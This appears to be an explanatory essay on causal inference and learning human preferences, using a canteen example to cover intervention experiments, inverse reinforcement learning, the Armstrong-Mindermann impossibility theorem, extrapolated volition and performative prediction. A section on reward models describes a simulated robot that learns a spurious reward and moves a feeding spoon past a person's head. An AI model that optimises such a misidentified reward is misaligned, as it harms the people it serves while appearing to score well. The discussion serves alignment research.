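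The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates seeing from doing. P(vegetable | first) is the probability that Ana takes vegetables on a day when someone sees that dish standing first. P(vegetable | do(first)) is the probability if someone puts it there, whatever the cook would have done. Under the weather explanation,

P(vegetable | first) = 0.8

P(vegetable | do(first)) = 0.6.

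Deciding the dish's position by coin toss is an intervention. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) explain in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that an ideal intervention removes every arrow that points into a variable and leaves the other arrows in place. The coin toss removes the arrow from weather to position, but hot weather still affects Ana's appetite. However, the staff learn nothing about the cook's habits while a coin toss sets the position.

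Good records can sometimes replace the coin. Suppose the cook is less consistent, and puts the vegetable dish first on 45 of 50 hot days and 5 of 50 cool days. Ana takes vegetables on 85 per cent of hot days and 35 per cent of cool days, regardless of position. The overall record would again show 80 and 40 per cent, but a designer who knew the weather could calculate

P(vegetable | do(first)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60.

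This calculation relies on the few days when the cook broke the habit. If the cook were perfectly consistent, there would be no hot days with the vegetable dish last, and so nothing to compare. The calculation also requires the designer to have thought of the weather, and the real confounder might be the cook on duty or the day of the week. The coin breaks the link between the dish's position and all of these, including confounders nobody has thought of.

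### How many experiments it takes

Records contain some information about the direction of causes. Suppose a late meeting makes Ana hungry, and hunger makes her choose the meat dish. She will then choose meat more often on days with late meetings, but this difference disappears when we compare days on which she is equally hungry. The same pattern would appear if choosing meat made her hungry and hunger caused the late meeting, or if hunger caused both the meeting and the choice. We need common sense to rule out these alternatives because the records fit them too.

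The pattern is different if a late meeting and a missed breakfast both cause hunger. The two causes may be unrelated overall, but if Ana is hungry on a day when she ate breakfast, her meeting probably ran late. Hunger is a collider here, a variable with two arrows pointing into it.

When variables have no hidden common causes, two graphs imply the same pattern of associations if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Such graphs form a Markov equivalence class. Three variables allow 25 graphs, which fall into 11 classes. The largest class contains the six graphs that connect every pair, so when every pair is connected, a researcher cannot infer the direction of any arrow from the associations. To narrow the choice within a class, the researcher needs data from interventions, as *Active Causal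 Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes, or further assumptions.

Eberhardt and colleagues calculated how many experiments are enough to find the whole graph. If each experiment randomises a single variable, N variables require N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables, the worst case requires log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down. For eight variables, that is four experiments instead of seven.

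Fewer experiments are needed because each can test many pairs of variables at once. Suppose the experimenter randomises A but not B. If the two stay correlated whatever other variables the experimenter controls for, A directly causes B. If they don't, either B causes A or there is no direct link, and an experiment that randomises neither shows which.

The experimenter can set up the first kind of test for all pairs of eight variables by giving each variable a three-digit binary code from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same with the second and third digits. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable but not the other. The fourth experiment records the variables without randomising any.

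These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no bias in who enters the sample, and data that show every association exactly. Research on human choice can rarely meet these conditions. Mixing people whose choices have different causes in one sample, such as the canteen's coastal and hill customers, has the same effect as a hidden cause. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that N single-variable experiments would still be enough with hidden causes.

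### Choosing environments to find a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because many reward functions fit what a person does in one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of data, two reward functions can be indistinguishable in the training environment and still differ by any amount in any new one where actions have different effects.

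Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. They call the first representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. A reward function that values everything equally also fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out. They consider this kind of ambiguity superficial.

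Experimental ambiguity arises when different preferences would lead a person to behave the same way in the environment where they are observed. In one example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y, which is on some of the shortest routes, is slightly rewarding too. An experimenter can settle this by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only four, y must be rewarding.

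Amin and Singh proved that a learner free to build any environment can eliminate experimental ambiguity to any desired accuracy. With eight dishes, their method would work as follows:

1. The learner offers Ana the dishes in four pairs, then pairs off the winners until one dish is left. This takes three rounds and finds her favourite. Three more rounds find the dish she likes least. The learner gives these two dishes the values 1 and 0.
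2. It then offers each other dish against a lottery between the best and the worst. Suppose Ana prefers soup to a 50 per cent chance of the best dish, but prefers a 75 per cent chance of the best dish to soup. Soup is then worth between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next lottery offers 62.5 per cent.

Each lottery halves the range, and the learner can test all the dishes in the same round, so seven rounds determine every value to within 0.01. The total is 13 rounds for eight dishes and 27 for 1,024 dishes. In general, the number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the designer will accept.

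The proof assumes that the person always chooses what she values most. If Ana does so only 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all seven of her answers about soup are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. After one early mistake, the search stays in the wrong half of the range. Asking each question several times would reduce the effect of random mistakes, but it would not remove a consistent bias. If Ana likes certainty for its own sake, she will choose each dish over the lotteries too often, and the learner will overestimate the dish's value however many times it asks.

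Real experimenters are also limited in the environments they can build, so Amin and Singh simulated a learner that could only place walls in a maze of 100 squares, one worth 10 to the agent and five worth 1. The learner chose each maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the best average error was above 5.

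### Many tasks and many people

A learner can rarely choose what people do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that must act for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car. The person also brings values to every task that the learner doesn't know, such as consideration for the drivers in neighbouring spaces. If the learner does noticeably worse than the person wanted, the person shows it what she would have done.

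Even if the tasks come in the worst possible order, a suitable learner will make at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown values and ε is the loss the person will tolerate. With 10 unknown values and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes over the learner's lifetime. It may still never discover the person's reward function. If every task is the same, for example, it can copy her first demonstration and will learn nothing more. The limit also counts mistakes without regard to how bad they are.

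Researchers could also observe several people who already live in different environments. If one person follows the noisy-rationality model, her behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state, so a model with 100 states has 100 unknowns. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which observing a second person reduces these unknowns to a single harmless constant. The two people must share a reward function, and their environments or discount rates must differ enough.

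Observing any number of people is not enough to identify their preferences fully if part of the environment changes regardless of what they do. We cannot learn from Ana's lunches how much she enjoys hot weather, because her choices don't affect the temperature. This gap may not matter for planning her meals. In a simulated grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward function from any number of agents. But after observing four agents under different wind patterns, they could train a new agent to act optimally under a pattern none of the four had faced.

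It is reasonable to assume that simulated agents share a reward function, but doubtful that people do. A learner that pooled data from a customer on the coast and a customer in the hills would attribute their different tastes to their different environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest that observing one person in a changing environment would also provide the necessary data, but her values would have to stay the same throughout.

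A more recent method, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. It first tries every available environment in turn, then chooses whichever will most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward function. The main guarantees assume that the person follows a version of noisy rationality with a known β. If she doesn't, an extra error remains, in proportion to how far her behaviour falls short of optimal.

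### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

Reward models trained on comparisons can also learn to reward something that accompanies good behaviour rather than what causes it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward function, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a robot to score well on the reward model.

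| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward backward movement, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The data only showed which positions went with good feeding, and hardly ever included the positions where the robot put the spoon. The reward model's accuracy was high because testing it on more clips of the same kind could not reveal the error.

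Language models have the same problem with features such as length and confident tone. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it in Pearl's terms: the reward model learns what correlates with high ratings, but the developer wants to know what people would prefer if the language model gave a particular answer. The paper suggests assigning answer formats at random, so that format is no longer correlated with content.

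Raters can also introduce confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that users often write the prompts whose answers they judge. Medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model may learn from their ratings that people who ask medical questions want jargon, although a patient with the same question might not.

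Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with data in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models scored just under 55 per cent on the other group's prompts, where guessing would score 50. Mixing the prompts improved all three. A model trained to ignore the type of prompt did better than the others, but it could not make up for missing combinations of prompt type and labeller goal. The researchers had to use artificial labels for these combinations and gave the models each labeller's goal, which a company would not usually know.

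More data of the same kind would not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the error comes from how features occur together in the data, and further samples repeat the pattern. Its method adds ties, which are pairs of answers with equal content that differ in something irrelevant, such as length. Each answer in a pair is equally likely to be labelled the winner, so length no longer predicts which one wins. A small, well-chosen set of ties reduced the error about as much as a larger random set.

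Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also change the features the reward model should respond to. They use a language model to identify the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite the answer so that one of them is better or worse. Training on the resulting pairs of answers raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 per cent.

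The ties and the rewrites are interventions on text, but nobody asks people which answer they prefer in the new pairs. The researchers decide in advance that length is irrelevant, or let a language model decide that accuracy matters, and label the pairs accordingly. This makes a reward model follow the list of relevant qualities more closely. To find out whether the list is right, researchers would have to change one quality at a time and ask people again. Even then, if people prefer the longer answer, someone has to decide whether to respect that preference or remove it as a bias.

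### Limits of experiments on people

The staff can toss a coin every morning because Ana has a new lunch every day, but they cannot run the same experiment on her childhood, which happened only once. Researchers can see what happened to a person but not what would have happened otherwise, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the fundamental challenge of causal inference. A trial such as the one with mentors in Bonn and Cologne gets around this by comparing groups, so it measures an average effect and cannot show what a mentor would have done for one particular child. A system that acts for an individual needs something close to that.

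No researcher can assign whole upbringings or cultures at random. Trials add one thing, such as a mentor, to a life that otherwise goes on as before. Culture is even harder to test, because people in a group influence each other and a fair test would need many groups. The study of rice and wheat farmers had only one farm of each kind.

The most important effects may also take decades to appear. A trial that enrolled newborns today could not measure their tastes at age 30 until the 2050s, and by then food, prices and customs will have changed. Shorter studies can mislead, as the first-year figures on automatic enrolment did.

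Results from one place may not hold in another. The lessons in patience worked in Istanbul, but similar programmes elsewhere had much smaller effects on average. Likewise, Ana's coin tosses show only how the position of dishes affects her choices at one counter. Position might not matter in a cafeteria where she can see all the dishes from the door.

Experiments on people also require their consent, and asking for it can affect the result. If the staff tell Ana that they are moving the dishes to see what she does, she may look past the first dish on purpose, but if they don't tell her, they are experimenting on her without her consent. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, and random assignment among volunteers does not correct for that.

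The way researchers ask about preferences can also shape the answers, as the casino bets showed. Suppose a labeller picks the same answer in 75 per cent of contexts. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, she may have a weak preference, no preference, or a habit such as choosing the answer on the left. Randomising the order would expose the habit, but it would not separate a weak preference from none. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which labellers did not notice that researchers had swapped their stated preferences. A follow-up question may therefore not reveal what a labeller originally wanted.

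### What can stand in for an experiment

A designer can safely assume that Ana's lunch did not cause the weather or her childhood, and so can rule out every graph with an arrow from her lunch to either one. Eberhardt and colleagues note that such knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed.

Other assumptions matter more and are harder to justify. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which ordinary preference data support causal conclusions. The main ones are that no unrecorded factor influences both what people see and what they prefer, and that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. Researchers cannot check the first condition from the same data, because the data don't include unrecorded factors.

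Theory can also narrow the set of possible reward functions. In a model of a company's investments, changes in productivity outside the company's control made the reward function impossible to identify. Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly by assuming that it depended on only three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. Economists have reasons for choosing those three, but nobody has a comparable list of what matters to Ana at lunch. If the designer's list is too short, the learner will still produce a definite answer, which may be wrong.

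Natural experiments use an event outside the researcher's control that changes a cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The border through Germany and the assignment of settlers to rice or wheat are examples, and both involve changes that no ethics committee would allow a researcher to make. The event doesn't have to determine the cause completely. Suppose a delivery van brings the vegetables, and the vegetable dish stands first on 70 per cent of days when the van is on time but only 30 per cent of days when it is late. If position causes Ana's choice, she will take vegetables on

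0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 per cent of days when the van is on time, and

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 per cent of days when it is late.

Dividing the 16-point difference by the 40-point change in how often the dish comes first gives 0.4, the same effect we would have measured by choosing the dish's position with a coin toss. If only the weather affects Ana's choice, the difference should be zero. Economists call the van's punctuality an instrument. The method works only if punctuality has nothing to do with Ana's appetite except through the position of the dish. If the van is usually on time in hot weather and late in the cold, the weather confounds the comparison again.

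## What remains open when behaviour is fully known

Suppose the canteen staff have run every experiment they can think of, and the learner has Ana's complete policy, meaning it can predict what she will choose at any counter, in any weather and however hungry she is. Before it orders her hospital meals, it still has to work out which of those choices gave her what she values and which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of data about her behaviour can show which are which.

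### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and the planner p that turns it into behaviour. If her policy is π, a pair fits her when

p(R) = π.

The learner knows π and wants R, but it can't get from one to the other without p.

The noisy-rationality formula is one possible planner. With β = 1, it turns Ana's 60 vegetable lunches in 100 into a difference in value of 0.41. Someone with β = −1 would more often choose what she values less. The ratio of Ana's vegetable lunches to her meat lunches would then be

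exp(−1 × [R(vegetable) − R(meat)]),

which equals 1.5 if the difference in value is −0.41. So Ana may like vegetables and choose fairly well, or dislike them and choose perversely. Both accounts predict the same lunches.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this holds in general, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof needs only a planner that produces Ana's policy whatever reward function it receives. She might value meat above everything, or care only about the colour of the trays, and still eat exactly as she does. Observing a person in new environments, such as mazes with the walls moved, doesn't help. Her choices there reveal what she values if she chooses well, but they could also come from a planner that chooses badly in every maze.

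This ignorance can lead a system to choose badly. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a system has to order one of two dishes for Ana, the wrong dish can give her up to 2 less reward than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever a system does, it loses at least half of the largest possible amount under some reward function.

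They also compare their result to David Hume's point that a description of how things are never implies how they ought to be without a further assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Many theories usually fit the same data, and scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might expect this rule to exclude the perverse Ana. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three pairs that are very simple by this measure but useless to a value learner:

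| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

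A system that acted on the second pair would try to keep Ana doing exactly what she does now, including anything she regrets.

Suppose the shortest program that predicts Ana's behaviour is a million characters long. No pair of planner and reward function that fits her can be much shorter, because adding one line to apply the planner to the reward function would turn the pair into a program that predicts her. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines more than the million characters, so all three are close to the minimum. Counting running time as well as length makes no real difference. A designer could exclude these three pairs by hand, but others would remain, such as one in which Ana wants nothing on some days and is perfectly rational on the rest.

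The perverse Ana is an example of a fourth kind of pair. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the opposite one:

(−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Putting a minus sign on both halves of the right pair gives another pair that fits Ana's behaviour equally well and is about as short. A system that acted on the reversed pair would work against everything she values. Asking her what she likes would not expose the error, because her answers are part of the behaviour that both pairs fit. On the reversed account, she asks for vegetables because she speaks against her own preferences, just as she chooses against them at the counter.

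### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. A designer could invent one in which the right pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function and reversing the signs of both. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and has no upper limit.

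This gap in the argument doesn't help a designer much. All ordinary programming languages can express a minus sign briefly, and she could only invent a language that favours the right pair if she already knew which pair was right.

The two pairs are about equally short, because a program that picks the highest of several numbers is about as long as one that picks the lowest. If their lengths differed by a few bits, the difference would come from a quirk of the programming language and would not be evidence about Ana. It could still affect the odds, since one common version of Occam's razor halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If the reversed pair needed ten more bits, the odds against it would be about 1,000 to 1.

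The rest of the argument is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of each such effect and classify it as a bias, while classifying paying more for better chocolate as a sign of what people value.

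Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a long pair could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Ana's brain works by applying a planner to a set of values, the shortest program that predicts her may do the same. The pairs in the table would then contain that program and be slightly longer. Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would equally show that Occam's razor fails in physics, which few people conclude. A theory in physics combines laws with starting conditions, but one could replace the laws with a list of everything that ever happens, and any theory has an equivalent version with two negations that cancel out.

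Armstrong answered that physicists who could predict everything would have solved their problem, but a learner that can predict everything Ana does must still divide her behaviour into values and mistakes. This is a good answer for the reversed pair. Two physical theories that differ only by cancelling negations make the same predictions, so nobody has to choose between them, but the two accounts of Ana lead to different choices of lunch. Kokotajlo's objection does weaken the conjecture about length, but he still suspects that simplicity isn't enough. The best explanation of a brain will probably have many parts, and people will have to argue about which parts a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

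### Shared judgements and self-models

People solve this problem every day. Most of Ana's colleagues would agree that she likes vegetables, and that leaving her purse on the counter was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone.

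A learner could use these shared judgements by learning to predict which actions people call mistakes. But these predictions are still about behaviour, so the designer must also assume that the judgements are a good guide to Ana's values. The judgements also vary more than the easy cases suggest. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Ten years earlier, Slovic and Tversky had found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Shared judgement probably rules out the perverse Ana, because nobody would believe in her. It is a weaker guide to whether an employee who keeps the default savings rate wants that rate.

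Another possible assumption is that people make good use of limited time and attention, an idea called resource rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it as a way to narrow down the possible biases. It would exclude the reversed pair, since someone who reliably picks what she values least isn't using her time and attention well. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the idea extremely hard to apply. They add that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, a comparison they reject.

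Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob, have judged from his confidence that he will win, and be calling so that he wins more. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites. Evidence of whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner would distinguish them, but getting it would first require identifying which part of her brain represents "the cards".

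In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong suggests relying on how people model themselves, so that a person's values are the ones they model themselves as having. When Ana plans next week's lunches, she may think about which dishes she likes but not about where they will be on the counter. Her model of herself then leaves out position, which is a reason to treat its effect on her choices as a bias. The case is stronger if she resists the effect whenever she notices it, for instance by asking a colleague to read her the menu before she can see the counter.

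Self-models can be wrong, however. A donor may believe that she wants to help the poor but give only when others are watching. The simplest explanation of her donations is then a different motive from the one in her self-model. People also revise their self-models. A reader of Armstrong's proposal gave the example of a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing her mind about whether it gives her something she values, though the experience stays the same. Armstrong replied that it is indeterminate in principle whether some drives are values or biases, but that people can judge this well in practice.

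### Choosing how to model a person

The theorem leaves open the possibility that Ana has one true reward function, hidden behind her behaviour. Charlie Steiner, in *Goodhart*, rejects this picture. Ana is a physical system, and even a complete description of her brain would allow several accounts of what she wants, each of which fits the facts. To get any preferences out of that description, someone has to choose how to model her. The choices include:

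- **The state of her surroundings.** Ana's record implies that she prefers vegetables when they stand first and meat when they stand last. Both preferences fit real choices, and nothing in her brain marks one position as the standard one.
- **The physical system that counts as Ana.** Suppose she takes vegetables on 75 days in 100 when her phone reminds her to, and on 50 without the reminder. If the phone belongs to her surroundings, the reminder is an outside push and she has no preference of her own. If it is one of the ways in which she runs her life, like a shopping list, the difference in value is ln(75/25), or about 1.10.
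- **How to resolve conflicts.** Ana says she wants to eat less meat, but orders it whenever she is tired. Someone has to decide how much weight to give to what she says and how much to what she orders.

Steiner also points out that people use different models of themselves without noticing. "I like dancing" describes a way to spend an evening, while "I like the taste of sugar" describes a sensation that lasts a few seconds. A system that modelled a person only as a series of sensations might infer that Steiner should stay at home and eat sugar.

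The choice of model also affects how a system should handle disagreement. In another of Steiner's examples, ten models rate a meal out of ten. Nine give it 2, and the last gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a system that averaged the ratings would choose this meal over one that all ten models rate 9. Averaging would make sense if one of the models were true and the system didn't know which. Steiner thinks no model is the true one, and would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings. He doesn't expect the strange situations where reasonable models of a person diverge to turn out to be wonderful for her, because the notion of her preferences breaks down there.

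One reader objected that the dependence on surroundings is harmless. A person may prefer apples in one setting and crisps in another, but a system can check which setting she is in. It needs only coherent preferences for each setting and coherent preferences among settings. If her preferences among settings also change with the setting, that is an ordinary inconsistency, like wanting an orange whenever she has an apple and an apple whenever she has an orange. Any theory of preferences needs a way to deal with such inconsistencies.

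Steiner answered that people don't have a coherent set of preferences even in a single setting. The casino gamblers' behaviour supports this, since their preferences reversed within one setting. Building a person's values from smaller, local sets of preferences leaves the same problem, because the learner must still infer the smallest sets from behaviour that is sometimes irrational. The reader's scheme might still work for Ana's lunches if her preferences are consistent when the dishes stay in the same positions.

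Steiner would choose models by learning how people want to be modelled. This is circular, because the learner needs a model of Ana to find out how she wants to be modelled. Steiner accepts the circularity, but because of it, the result can depend on the model the designer starts with. This matters little if most sensible starting models lead to similar results, but nobody has shown that they do. Steiner also lists as unsolved the related question of how simple the starting model can be if the system is still to learn that the values it should find are those of humans.

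### Idealised circumstances

Other proposals look for Ana's values in what she would want under better conditions. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, though the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not help him. A friend who knows where the diamond is would work out what Fred would choose if he knew too, and give him box B.

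In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extending this idea to all of humanity. His definition, which *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes in full, describes what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Under his proposal, the system should act on these wishes where they agree and the extrapolation converges.

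Fred's choice differs from his wish because he lacks a single fact, but most of the differences between Ana and an idealised Ana can't be traced to one missing fact. The designer must decide which facts she learns and in what order, how long she thinks, whom she talks to and when the process stops. One critic observed that some people would help her become wiser by sending her to an online forum about rational thinking, and others by sending her to church.

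*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. It is hard to say whether their wishes would ever converge, and the designer must also decide what the system does if they don't.

The broader approach is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the AI control problem. Even with a precise goal, someone still has to choose which conditions count as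 ideal.

### Adding up partial preferences

Armstrong's own research programme starts from the person as she is. It defines her preferences as comparisons she makes in her mental models, such as "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged". He calls these partial preferences because each concerns only one feature of a situation. The system would look for the ones Ana has now and those that a short question would bring out. The programme rules out long scenarios because they could sway her. The system would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, weight them and add them up.

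Suppose Ana's taste favours meat with a strength of 3, while her health and her colleagues' approval each favour vegetables with a strength of 2. Vegetables lead by 1. But she also wishes she cared less about what her colleagues think, and Armstrong would let such wishes change the weights. If this wish reduces the strength of approval from 2 to 0.5, meat leads by 0.5 and the system orders meat. The result depends on how much weight a person's wishes about their own preferences should have.

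This method gets around the theorem because it uses mental models as well as behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that identifying preferences with these comparisons is itself a normative assumption, which people choose and the facts do not require. The designer must also decide which questions are short enough, how to put different preferences on one scale, and how much to discount reactions to extreme situations. The method excludes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but the result will still reflect a person's cruelty.

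A reader doubted that a system could extend partial preferences to every situation. He values positive conscious experience, for example, but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet do this, and assigned the task to the part of the programme that works out what people's concepts refer to. He gave the whole approach at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI.

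### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to apply a standard such as what humanity would endorse on reflection. They would align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, they accept a learned reward function, because people readily trade price against quality. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. It should admit that it may not know what a person wants, and not assume that her preferences in one context hold in another. If she faces a hard choice between two careers, it should help her understand both without claiming to know which is better. It should also refuse to help her harm others.

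They argue that developers already do something like this but call it learning preferences. A labeller who compares two answers usually judges how helpful, harmless or truthful they are, not which one she would like to receive, so her choices are evidence about a standard.

At the hospital, a standard of this kind could require the system to offer Ana both dishes and describe them accurately, so an error about her taste would do less damage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still expect an assistant to learn what each user wants, so the system would have to assume that Ana asks for vegetables because she wants them. It would need a similar assumption about the labellers, because the same record of judgements could have come from people who deliberately marked the less helpful answer as better.

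A negotiated standard also depends on who takes part and how their views are combined. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. A simple majority vote would allow it, but a procedure that gave copyright holders a veto could forbid it. For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the labellers whom the harm would affect most, who may also know more about it. The canteen's customers might agree that the system should put vegetables first, but the result could differ if the cooks or the farmers who supply the meat also had a say.

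## When a prediction changes what it predicts

A model that predicts Ana's lunches perfectly may start to fail once the canteen publishes the predictions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, when he argued that theory and statistics could not forecast the economy. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and therefore changes the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

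Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing by train from his enemy Moriarty. If Holmes plans to go to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee this too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

A prediction can change people's behaviour in ways that make it false or help it come true. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic builds up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and shows it prominently, she becomes more likely to watch it. A value learner that publishes or acts on its predictions also changes the behaviour it learns from.

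### Finding a forecast that comes true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose 60 per cent of the canteen's customers take the vegetable dish when nobody announces anything. The canteen then posts that figure by the door. Some customers expect a long queue for vegetables and switch to meat, so only 50 per cent take vegetables. Write ŷ for the share the canteen posts and R(ŷ) for the share that results, and suppose that

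R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ.

If the posted forecast is 60 per cent, the actual figure is 50 per cent. But if the posted forecast is 53.3 per cent, the actual figure is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.533, so the forecast is still correct after everyone has read it.

Such a point exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. To prove this, let

h(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ.

When ŷ is 0, h equals R(0), which cannot be negative because it is a share of customers. When ŷ is 1, h equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If R has no jumps, neither does h, so h must equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1. At that point R(ŷ) = ŷ, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Simon illustrates the argument with a square, where any unbroken pencil line from the left side to the right side must touch the diagonal.

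The proof does not give a method for finding the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the canteen, trial and error would work, with the staff posting each outcome as the next forecast. Suppose they post 60 per cent and the outcome is 50. They then post 50 and get 55, and post 55 and get 52.5, so each error is half the size of the one before. If customers reacted more strongly, so that raising the forecast by 10 points lowered the outcome by 12, the errors would grow instead.

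Jordan (1980) studied a market in which people trade under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events*. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

### A person who defies predictions

Suppose the canteen makes a definite prediction about Ana alone, and she enjoys proving it wrong. She takes meat when the canteen posts "vegetables" and vegetables when it posts "meat", so both possible predictions are false. The theorem doesn't apply because her response jumps from one dish to the other.

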